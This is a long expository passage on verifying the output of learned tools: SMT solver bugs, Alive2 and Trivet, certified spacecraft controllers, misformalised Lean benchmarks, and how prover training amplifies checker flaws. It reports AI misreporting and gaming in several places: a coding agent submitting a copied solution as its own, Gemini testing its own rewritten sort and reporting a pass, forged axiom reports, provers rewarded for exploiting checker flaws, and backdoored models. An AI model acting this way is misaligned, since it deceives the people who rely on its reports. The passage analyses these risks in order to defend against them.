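SMT solvers extend SAT solvers with arithmetic and other theories, and verification tools often accept their answers without a certificate. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* shows why this is dangerous. TBTL builds NAVe, a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. NAVe uses the SMT solver cvc5 to check whether any values would violate a property, and treats "unsatisfiable" as proof that the program is safe. While testing NAVe, the team found that cvc5 reported "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has solutions.

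The bug was in a shortcut for sums of the form b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ and so on, where each b is meant to be a bit. With three bits, the sum is at most 7, so a larger total is a contradiction. This reasoning is valid only if every b is 0 or 1. cvc5 drew the conclusion before checking this, and one such sum could make it reject an entire formula. The fix moved six lines of code so that the check comes first. One of the original developers of that part of cvc5 approved the change, which was merged into the main version on 27 February 2026. TBTL warns that tools relying on cvc5 could have approved a flawed program, but it names no program that was wrongly approved.

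Nothing had checked the solver's "unsatisfiable" answer, though TBTL's account describes such an answer as a machine-checked proof of correctness. If NAVe had required a certificate and a sound checker for it, the bug would have produced a rejected certificate instead of a false verdict, because a formula with a solution has no valid refutation. Certificates for this kind of arithmetic may require heavy computation or be unavailable, in which case the solver is part of the trusted computing base.

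### Synthesising a program from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between a proposer and a verifier. The proposer offers a program that meets the specification on all the inputs collected so far. The verifier looks for an input on which the program fails, and adds any it finds to the collection.

Suppose the secretary wants a formula that gives the number of matches without a loop. The proposer starts with "0". The verifier returns the counterexample n = 2, where the right total is 1. The proposer then tries "n − 1", which is correct for two teams. The verifier returns n = 4, where the formula gives 3 but the right total is 6. The third proposal, n(n − 1)/2, fits both cases, and the verifier finds no counterexample.

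The proposer can be a neural network, since a bad proposal wastes only one round and the counterexample rules out others like it. The process may never end if there are infinitely many candidates. If it does end, the last search has found no counterexample, and that result needs a certificate like any other "no". Here the proof with the loop's invariant supplies the certificate. Jain and colleagues point out that users of FOSSIL 2.0, a tool that synthesises controllers with this method, must trust an SMT solver and the solver's floating-point interface.

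### Proving each optimisation correct after the fact

Compilers rewrite programs to make them faster. Proving that an optimiser never makes a mistake is hard, especially if the optimiser is a neural network. Translation validation instead checks each output against the program it came from. CryptOpt (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) used a related check. It randomly altered the machine code of cryptographic routines, timed the results on real processors, and used an equivalence checker verified in Coq to confirm that the code still computed the right function.

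LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, has a similar check called Alive2, published in 2021. It can't simply test whether two programs are equal, because LLVM leaves some behaviour undefined and optimisers take advantage of this. It tests for refinement, which Liao and colleagues define as follows for every input:

- If the source triggers immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, the target may do anything.
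- If the source returns "poison", LLVM's marker for an ill-defined value, the target may return poison or any other value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

When the source has no undefined behaviour, the two programs must agree on every input. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026), Alive2 turns the comparison into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. Its approval therefore depends on trusting Z3's answer that no solution exists, and Philipp's tests caught Z3 giving wrong answers of this kind. Alive2 also unrolls each loop only a fixed number of times and does not check later passes.

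Both weaknesses affect the learned optimiser in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026), whose output Alive2 checks. The optimiser is a language model trained on the output of Wyvern, a hand-written optimiser that delays computing a function's argument until the function needs it. The 2,307 functions in the training set came from eight C libraries, and Wyvern had changed 615 of the functions. On LLVM's test suite, the model's first output failed a check for 19 programs. Seventeen of these outputs had only syntax errors, and two also had errors of meaning. Alive2 accepted all 19 programs after two to nine rounds of feedback.

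Singh and colleagues report no changes of meaning in the accepted code. But they used Alive2 both to accept the code and to evaluate the results, so the experiment could not have revealed an error that Alive2 misses. The check did not make the code fast either. Programs from the learned optimiser took on average almost twice as long to run as Wyvern's, and only 9.8% ran faster. According to *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), LLVM's developers require evidence of both correctness and speed, and may reject a correct rewrite that complicates the compiler without a worthwhile gain in speed.

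Some learned optimisers rely on tests alone. *SuperCoder* (2025) reports a model that rewrites assembly code to run on average 1.46 times as fast as the output of the compiler gcc at a high optimisation setting, with a test pass rate of 95.0%. That is a much better speed result than Singh and colleagues', but the user knows only how the rewritten program behaved on the tests.

Trivet requires a Lean proof instead of trusting the solver's answer. A program with no learned part writes the refinement theorem and the routine parts of the proof, leaving gaps for OpenAI's gpt-5.5 to fill. In parallel, the model looks for a counterexample, which Lean confirms by computing the results with and without the optimisation. Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 optimisations, half of them valid. It proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones, leaving one undecided.

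One of their examples has a loop that first divides n by a, rounding down, and then repeatedly subtracts b from the result x while a counter q records the subtractions. The optimised program divides n by ab once. With n = 47, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop starts from 15 and subtracts 4 three times, and 47/12 also rounds down to 3. The model's invariant is

q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(ab)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. It holds at the start, when q = 0 and x = ⌊n/a⌋. Each subtraction raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x/b⌋ by 1. At the exit x is less than b, so ⌊x/b⌋ is 0 and q is the answer. The full invariant also says that ab is neither zero nor too large for 64 bits. Unlike Alive2's check, this proof covers any number of passes.

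On 30 valid loop-free optimisations with fixed-size numbers, Alive2 proved 20 within two hours and Trivet proved all 30. The comparison favours Trivet somewhat, because the researchers chose 15 of the 30 for being hard for tools like Alive2. On the 15 easy ones, Alive2 needed less than a second each, while Trivet typically needed almost eight minutes. It would make sense to run Alive2 first as a filter and keep Lean for the final check. Trivet handles only integer operations and simple loops so far, and its users still have to trust the Lean model of LLVM and the program that writes the theorem.

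### Controllers that come with a proof

A controller reads the state of a machine and sets its motors or thrusters. Jain and colleagues asked whether language models could help design spacecraft controllers whose behaviour a checker can confirm. They studied docking under a speed limit, pursuit of a manoeuvring target, and control of a spacecraft's orientation. They compared GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss. The models only propose numbers for a formula whose form the researchers fixed in advance, and none of them runs on the spacecraft.

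For docking, the state z consists of two position and two velocity coordinates, and the thrust is Kz, where K is a table of eight numbers. The proposer supplies K and a second table, P, which defines the certificate V(z) = zᵀPz. V measures how far the spacecraft is from its goal, with position and velocity weighted by P. The checker confirms that each step multiplies V by at most a fixed factor ρ < 1. It also confirms that, for some level c, the states with V ≤ c include every planned starting state and all obey the speed limit.

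These conditions do the same work as the loop's invariant. The spacecraft starts inside the set, each step keeps it there, and no state in the set breaks the speed limit. The certificate also gives a time bound. If V is at most c₀ at the planned starts and always at least α‖z‖², then after n steps

α‖z‖² ≤ ρⁿc₀.

Docking is complete when the spacecraft is within 2 cm of its goal and moving at no more than 2 cm per second. This happens by the first n for which the right-hand side is at most α(0.02)².

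The search kept a population of candidates. On docking and pursuit, a language model wrote about one proposal in eight, and random changes to earlier designs produced the rest. A checker tested each certificate within milliseconds, using exact fractions, by trying to write the required inequality as a sum of squares with positive weights. After the search, the researchers used templates to produce Lean proofs for selected designs, mainly the best one from each method. The time bound also needed exact arithmetic, because for one value of ρ, floating-point logarithms gave 10,000 steps where the correct answer was 10,001.

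The claims in the paper rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Selected designs obey the speed limit and dock within N steps, keep the target within a bound whatever it does with its limited thrust, or turn towards the desired orientation from within a stated region | Lean proofs that use only the three standard axioms |
| Each docking or pursuit candidate accepted during the search has a valid certificate, as does every final orientation design counted in the results | Exact fractions, without Lean |
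| One search method does better than another; simulated costs and paths; orientation scores during the search | Floating-point calculations and statistics, without proof |

The Lean results are strong within their model. The pursuit theorem covers all of a target's manoeuvres, whereas a simulation can try only some. The evidence that language models design better controllers is weaker. On docking, Sol and Astra reached median bounds of 38 and 38.5 steps, compared with 52 for the best standard method. A classical optimiser that also tuned the certificate reached 40, and the researchers detected no difference between it and either model. On pursuit, the leading designs lost their advantage when the equations accounted for thrusters that hold their setting throughout each step. On orientation control, no model detectably beat the best classical search when the model wrote about a fifth of the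 proposals. Opus did when it wrote all of them, though its median result was still below that of a hand-tuned controller.

A controlled docking experiment without a language model showed the checker's effect more clearly. Two random searches ranked designs by the same simulated cost, but one reserved half the places among the survivors for designs with valid certificates. That search produced 515 new certified designs out of 10,120, and the other produced none. Jain and colleagues then looked for new certificates for 9,399 of the uncertified controllers and found only two. The rest may be safe, but these methods could not prove it. At least for this problem, a certificate is much easier to obtain if the search looks for it from the beginning.

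The checker did not protect the experiment from copying. In a pilot run, a coding agent found an earlier solution in the project's files and submitted it as its own, with a bound of 9,484 steps on the scale used in that run. After the researchers hid the files, the same run reached only 24,629. The copied design had a valid certificate, so anyone who only wanted a controller could have used it. But it was worthless as evidence of the agent's ability, and the researchers discarded the run. Their reviewers also found that a proof file could forge the build report on its axioms, which is a weakness in how the pipeline accepted proofs rather than in the kernel.

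### Costs that remain after checking

Even when its results are checked, a learned tool may be slow or fail to produce a proof that passes, and giving it less to do can help. When Liao and colleagues had the model write Trivet's proofs without the prepared structure, 26 of the proofs failed. In the cases that succeeded both with and without the structure, using it cut the average time by 75.9% and the average cost by 88%.

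Proofs can also grow so long that checking them becomes the slowest part of the work. Kommuru and colleagues recommend using external solvers only for well-defined kinds of problem and leaving small steps to the kernel. Jain and colleagues searched again for certificates with fewer terms to shorten the Lean files on orientation control. In one case the shorter certificate did not achieve the required rate of improvement, so they kept the longer one.

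A proof can be hard to read for reasons other than its size. The invariant of the secretary's loop shows why the program works, but the identity that helped the coding agent repair its proof contains a 46-digit number and gives a reader little insight. Jain and colleagues can't explain why the certificates the models proposed have the shape they do.

This becomes a practical problem when requirements change. The docking designs from the leading methods lost their certificates when the researchers tightened the speed limit or moved the starting points farther out. When they halved the strength of one thruster, only one of the 20 designs Astra had produced in a text-only setting still passed. After being told about the weaker thruster, Astra found new designs in all four runs that finished before the budget ran out, with a median bound of 38 steps.

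Proofs need maintenance even if the requirements stay the same, because a new version of a library can break them. Jain and colleagues generate their Lean files from templates, and an automatic build rechecks every file, so one correction to a template can repair many proofs. A long proof that a neural network wrote from scratch has no template, so if it breaks, its owners must run another search or understand the proof well enough to repair it themselves. Liu and colleagues estimate that formalising the lemmas of a single paper in Prosa can take several weeks, even for people with moderate experience of the library.

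## Statements, definitions and specifications need an audit

A learned tool can search for a proof without supervision because the formal statement stays fixed during the search. If that statement is wrong, a correct proof of it is worth little and will not reveal the problem.

A checker receives a formal statement and a proof, but not the intention behind them. Suppose the league secretary wants a program that lists the teams' points with the highest first, while the secretary of a golf club wants scores listed with the lowest first. Both send the kernel the same file, which contains a program that sorts numbers in ascending order and a proof that it does so. The kernel must return the same verdict for both, even though only the golf club wants the order that the theorem guarantees. Another tool could also take the two English requests as input, but no fixed rules determine whether an English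 sentence and a formal one mean the same thing, so someone would have to decide how far to trust the tool's answer.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the golf club's programmer writes this specification: for every input list, each number in the output is no larger than the next. A learned tool that has to write a program and prove it correct could submit this:

```
sort(scores):
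    return []
```

The proof is very short because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to be out of order, and the kernel rightly accepts the theorem. Given the scores 72, 68 and 72, the program returns an empty list. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes properties, which should always or never hold, from a specification, which describes what a system does. "The output is in order" is only a property, and a program can have it without sorting its input.

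The missing condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring equally often in both. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a website for learning five proof assistants, where the insertion-sort example requires both conditions. With this condition added, the statement is false for the program above, because 72 occurs twice in the input and never in the empty list. A sound kernel will reject every attempted proof, so the tool has to write a different program.

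Any two programs that meet both conditions return the same list, because the smallest number has to come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. But the conditions don't limit how long a program takes. It could try every possible order until it finds a sorted one, which could mean about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts for 20 different scores. And if the club sorts players by score, two programs that meet the conditions can return different lists, because players with equal scores can appear in either order.

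### Ways to get a formal statement wrong

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects misformalisations from benchmarks, the sets of formal problems that researchers use to compare provers. In one case, from a benchmark called CombiBench, the hypotheses are contradictory, which makes the theorem true whatever its conclusion. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word made of the letters a and b, whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number below N be a period. But Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, counts 0 as a period of every word, since shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word could meet the requirement, so a prover could derive a contradiction in a few lines without solving the actual problem. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected it.

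Other statements are too weak because the translator left out part of the problem. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires a proof of an inequality about triangles and a description of when equality holds. Widely used Lean versions include only the inequality. Another exercise, from algebra, is to prove that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version doesn't require the natural number p to be prime, so p = 1 satisfies it trivially.

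A statement can also be too weak because it assumes too much. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise an algebra paper, which took the model eight days. Two days later, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem depended on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean's list of axioms doesn't show this kind of gap, because a hypothesis is part of the statement. Further work removed the extra hypotheses.

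Lean's conventions cause errors that are harder to notice. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so 2/0 is 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 when the numbers are natural numbers. The benchmark FormalMath contains the true statement that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. For a = 1, 2, 3 the first formula gives 2, 5, 10, and for b = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 the second gives 2, 1, 2, 5, 10. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where 1 − 4, 4 − 8 and 9 − 12 are all 0. The second list becomes 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 and never contains 2, so the formal statement is false.

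A convention can also make a meaningless statement a theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to this. Let n be the least natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Mathlib's function for the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean accepts the equation with n = 0 and r = 1.

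Translators sometimes replace the definition of the object under study. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by several proof engineers, describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to test an insertion sort that they had deliberately broken. The model rewrote the sort correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported a pass. Other replacements are harmless. The benchmark ProofNet originally spelled out what a "perfect set" is because Mathlib had no definition of one, and a later version of the benchmark uses the definition Mathlib has since added. Mathematicians treat the two as the same, but in Lean someone has to prove that they agree.

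Finally, a translation can replace a hard problem with an easier one. In a 1981 Olympiad problem, the solver must find f(4, 1981) for a given function f. The Lean version requires only a rule that gives f(4, y + 1) from f(4, y), which is one step towards the answer. A better-known case is Paul Erdős's Problem 124. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the AI prover Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

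### How common these errors are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 10,318 statements from 13 versions of five benchmarks. They used checkers, small programs that run inside Lean and look for particular hazards. When a statement contains a/b, for example, one checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not 0, and issues a warning if it fails. Other checkers look for small values that make a statement false, or try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. The checkers issued 4,833 warnings in total, and the researchers class 398 of these as proven defects.

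| Benchmark version | Statements | Warnings | Classed as proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, before correction | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, after correction | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, an early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, as corrected by the company Harmonic | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

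The totals don't give an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems. The proven defects also differ in kind, and half of them (199) are axioms in ProverBench. An added axiom spoils a test, because a prover can cite it instead of proving anything, but it doesn't show that a statement is false. Without the axioms, ProverBench and FormalMath each have fewer than three proven defects per hundred statements. The true rate must be higher, because these checkers don't compare a statement with the original problem and so can't detect that part of it was lost in translation. Many of the warnings probably point to real hazards too, since the researchers labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 correct.

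These defects distort comparisons between provers because they can lower or raise scores. The researchers ran two provers on 20 statements with proven defects, and neither solved any. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. But both provers' scores on ProofNet fell after its weakened statements were repaired. The paper also reports loopholes in the programs that grade provers.

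Careful people make these mistakes as well. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team formalised by hand 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal and reviewed the results. They then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check the formal statements, and the models found misformalisations in 11 of them (22%). In another seven cases, the models found that the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which it was false. The team confirmed and fixed the problems before releasing the dataset. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of misformalisations by 2 October 2026.

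The figures for translation by models alone are less systematic, and some look much worse. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta's paper reported a success rate of 56% for the target statements of one book. Jack McCarthy went through that book's statements, could not find one without a fatal error, and put the accurate share at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the project had proved only those parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. These are forum comments on two of the 26 books, so they don't give a rate for the whole project. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems, and those checks had passed the statements that McCarthy rejected.

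Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate all mathematical text faithfully. Their example about the least number n generalises to a family of texts, each of which refers to a number that may or may not exist. Deciding which of these numbers exist is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. This result limits a translator that must decide whether each number exists. A translator could avoid this decision by writing "such an n exists" as a separate claim and telling the user that it is unproved.

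### What the available audits catch and miss

The most direct audit is to read the theorem and every definition it depends on, including those in the library. The hypothesis in the CombiBench problem about words looks correct unless the reader knows that Mathlib counts 0 as a period. Readers also make mistakes, as the Annals team's review shows. Even Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem to have misjudged one case, a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise asks for a subspace U that T maps onto T's whole range and that shares only the zero vector with T's null space. Ammanamanchi and colleagues fault the Lean version for omitting finite dimension, which they call essential. But with the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space is such a U. The Lean statement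 is therefore true, and more general than the exercise.

An auditor can use a prover to try to prove the negation of the formal statement. This can expose false statements, such as the FormalMath problem with truncated subtraction, but it misses every error that leaves the statement true. The theorem about the empty list is true, and so is any theorem with contradictory hypotheses. To detect contradictory hypotheses, the auditor can use the prover to try to derive a contradiction from them alone. A failed attempt at either proof doesn't show that the statement is true or that its hypotheses are consistent.

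Running the specification on examples works well for programs, provided that the examples include wrong answers. For the scores 72, 68, 72, the specification "the output is in order" correctly accepts 68, 72, 72. It also accepts an empty list, but nobody sees this flaw without testing that wrong answer. For a theorem, the equivalent is to look for an object that satisfies all the hypotheses. Trying the repeating word ab, whose shortest period is 2, would have shown that it fails the CombiBench definition of a shortest period. This audit misses cases that nobody thought to try, and many mathematical definitions involve infinite objects that a computer can't simply evaluate.

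Mutation testing produces wrong answers more methodically. The tester makes deliberate changes to a correct program and checks whether the specification rejects the results. Here are four altered sorting programs with the input 72, 68, 72, judged by three specifications:

| Altered program | Output | In order | In order, with the same numbers present | In order, with each number as often as before |
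|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | nothing | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Sorts, but drops repeats | 68, 72 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Tries every order until one is sorted | 68, 72, 72 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Puts the highest number first | 72, 72, 68 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The first two rows reveal weak specifications. The third shows that none of the specifications limits the running time. Mutation testing measures how much a specification rules out, but not whether it describes the right task. In the last row, all three specifications reject the program the league secretary wanted, which puts the highest number first.

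Another way to audit a statement is to translate it a second time. Someone who hasn't seen the original request can turn the formal statement back into English, and the request's author can compare the two. Bastounis and colleagues object that the new English text needs the same check for faithfulness as the formal one did. Or a second translator can formalise the request independently, and a prover can try to show that the two versions are equivalent. An equivalence proof can be uninformative, though, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. Suppose one translator writes "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and another writes "there are infinitely many primes". Lean can prove both, so it can also prove that each implies the other. It is more informative to compare definitions, for example by proving that two definitions of "perfect set" pick out the same sets. Agreement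 still won't expose an error that both translators make or one that was already in the source. ProverBench contains a problem whose English text swaps two variables in the solution to an equation, and two faithful translators would both reproduce the swap.

A second language model can judge the translation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems for which they had labelled errors, asking about six types of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. It did best on wrong definitions, with a combined score of 0.57, and worst on mistranslated logic, with 0.18, where 1 means finding every error without a false alarm. The researchers recommend such judges as a first filter before human review. Newer models may do better, and those that audited the Annals statements found errors that people had missed.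 Nobody has found another error in that dataset since its release, but some may remain.

Repeated approval by similar models provides less assurance than the same number of independent reviews. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript that passed three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex after GPT-6 Pro had repaired its proof. OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, then found another error that broke the proof. That error was in the reasoning, but models that judge translations into formal statements may share blind spots in the same way.

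### OpenAI's manuscripts and their Lean files

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing open problems. An internal model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that someone who only wants to check the translation into Lean can read 12 formal statements, listed by name in OpenAI's files, instead of the 249-page manuscript. The reader also needs the definitions behind those statements, which take some work in fields such as operator algebras. The saving is greater still for Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose 13 million lines establish a one-line statement: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ.

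OpenAI's files listed the August results as "agent-reviewed", so the list of 12 statements made a human audit easier but did not replace it. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no uses of "sorry" and that every step was therefore fully verified. This describes the proofs and does not show that the statements are right, since the theorem about the empty list has no "sorry" in its proof either. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs (2026)* treats the connection between manuscript and formalisation as an essential part of any assessment. It records the exact dates of the manuscript and the Lean files, which is sensible because either can change after an audit.

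A much larger release followed on 6 October. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counts 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems. About 42% of the headline results had Lean formalisations, according to OpenAI's notes as cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), so most had no formal statement to audit. Nagashima reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OSVerify found a substantial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

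The proof in a manuscript may differ from the Lean proof of the same result. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that the file compiled might conclude that the original argument was right.

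They found similar differences in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The manuscript claims that smooth solutions can break down in finite time, and OpenAI describes the accompanying Lean files as formalisations of its results. One lemma in the manuscript bounds the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5. The manuscript's argument leaves a sum over pairs of whole numbers k. Its terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough for the total to be finite. The Lean proof uses an extra derivative to get a fourth power, so it proves a weaker lemma than the manuscript's.

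Another manuscript estimate controls a pressure term by a quantity B, which measures the size of a velocity difference in a region. The Lean version also involves A, which measures how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The two proofs split the expression differently and use different inequalities, so neither estimate is just a rewording of the other.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's manuscript is wrong. They accept that a Lean proof establishes a faithfully translated theorem even if every intermediate lemma differs from the manuscript's. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore ignore these differences. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean file, and has to check the manuscript's argument or have that exact lemma formalised.

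### Whether a learned tool may draft the specification

Researchers disagree about whether a person may approve a specification that a learned tool has drafted. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, wants the verifier to check the answer and a person to check the question. He thinks deciding what to ask may be the part people can't delegate. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* goes further and writes the top-level statements with as little AI help as possible. The commenter also expects to make mistakes, but hopes they will be random, whereas a model's might be manipulative. The essay itself is more hopeful about AI help. It describes drawing out and validating specifications as a main route to secure programs, and argues that language models have unused potential there.

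People also get statements wrong, as the Annals audit showed, so there is a case for letting tools draft them. A tool can draft a statement in seconds, propose several versions and identify inputs on which they differ. For the golf club, the versions could differ on whether tied players keep their original order, which the secretary may never have considered.

The case against is that people may be worse at noticing a missing condition in a plausible draft than at thinking of the condition themselves. A draft that says only "the output is in order" contains nothing false for a reader to object to. The tool may also learn to leave conditions out if its training rewards accepted proofs, because weaker specifications are easier to prove. Bastounis and colleagues make a similar point about systems that keep revising a translation until Lean accepts it. The Annals audit can't settle this, because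 it used models to look for errors in other people's statements. It didn't test whether people can spot errors in a draft from a tool whose training rewards those errors.

The risk depends a good deal on whether the same tool drafts the specification and proves that the program meets it. If a person approves the specification and freezes it before any proof search begins, the prover can't weaken it to make the proof easier. A drafter trained separately, without reward for easy proofs, is also less likely to write a weak specification. The person should do more than read the specification before approving it, for example by choosing the correct outputs for some inputs and checking that the specification rejects altered programs. With these precautions a tool may write the draft, but the specification still counts as trusted.

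Another option is to prove the same simple property of many programs. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to produce Rocq proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries don't crash, under stated limits on the inputs and assumptions about execution. Reviewers can study one definition of "crash" closely and rely on it in every proof, so the audit takes much less work per program. But as Nagashima notes, Anthropic itself says these guarantees are limited by how adequate its specifications and machine models are. The proofs also don't show that a program's output is correct, since a sorting program that always returned an empty list would never crash.

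## Why a trained prover finds flaws in its checker

If the checker is sound, a bad proposer can only waste time. But real checkers contain mistakes, and so do the programs around them. The danger of a mistake depends on how often a proposer's output triggers it, so it matters which proposer produced a proof.

### Four threats and what each requires

The mildest threat is accidental error by a person or a tool. Such errors are unrelated to the checker's weaknesses, so a wrong proof gets through only if it hits a flaw by chance. The kernel and a check of the list of axioms catch nearly all of these errors, and tests on ordinary proofs give a fair idea of the remaining risk.

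A prover trained to get proofs accepted is more dangerous, even though nobody involved wants to cheat. Training favours any output that earns the reward, so a flaw anywhere between the model and the reward can shape what the model learns, including a flaw in the software that classifies Lean's messages as success or failure.

A supplier may also have tampered with a model or a library. A tampered model could behave normally in every test and produce a false proof only for one chosen theorem, so a good track record is weak evidence of safety. A tampered library could change a definition or run hostile code when Lean loads it. Users therefore need to build libraries from trusted source code, run the model's output in isolation and recheck the finished proof elsewhere.

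Finally, a person may use a model to pass off a false proof as valid. They can run a public checker as often as they like and publish only the attempt that passes. They can also choose misleading definitions and write the English summary, which the kernel doesn't check. A reader has to write the formal statement themselves or study the author's closely, and must assume the author tried to mislead human reviewers as well as the software.

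### How training turns an accident into a habit

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to train a prover. In expert iteration, the current model attempts problems it has not yet solved. The researchers add the attempts that Lean accepts to the training data, then train the next model on it. In each round of a later reinforcement learning stage, the model writes 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, and a proof earns 1 if the software counts it as verified and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write proofs like those that scored higher than others for the same problem.

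Neither stage records why a proof passed. If a proof passes because of a flaw in the checker, the model learns from it as it would from a correct proof.

Training gives such accidents more weight on hard problems. The standard form of the algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each proof's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of the 32 proofs pass, each passing proof scores 1, but if only one passes, it scores √31, or about 5.6. When the model can't find a valid proof, a proof that exploits a flaw is likely to be the only one that passes.

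The following calculation uses invented numbers to show the size of the effect. Suppose that one candidate in a billion triggers a flaw. The chance that at least one of a million independent attempts does so is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001.

If training raises the rate to one in ten thousand, a million attempts contain 100 such proofs on average. The chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

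Suppose each accepted exploit makes the next one ten times as likely. Five acceptances then raise the rate of exploits from one in a billion attempts to one in ten thousand. The first acceptance takes a billion attempts on average, or about 122,000 rounds at Ren and colleagues' pace of 8,192 attempts a round. The other four together take about 111 million attempts. Training is therefore much more likely to amplify a flaw that the model's ordinary proofs already trigger occasionally than one that requires a bizarre construction.

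Tests on ordinary proofs do not measure this risk. Suppose an auditor runs ten million ordinary wrong proofs through the checker and it rejects them all. By a standard statistical rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below three in ten million, but only for proofs like those in the test. The trained model's rate of one in ten thousand is more than 300 times higher with the same checker. If the model correctly proves a hard problem only once in 100,000 attempts, about ten of every eleven proofs of it that the checker accepts are false.

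### Three proofs that never reached the kernel

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025. Its larger model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. Ren and colleagues also reported the surprising result that the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, had solved 13 problems that the larger one had not. The smaller model often used two library lemmas about the sizes of sets. They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

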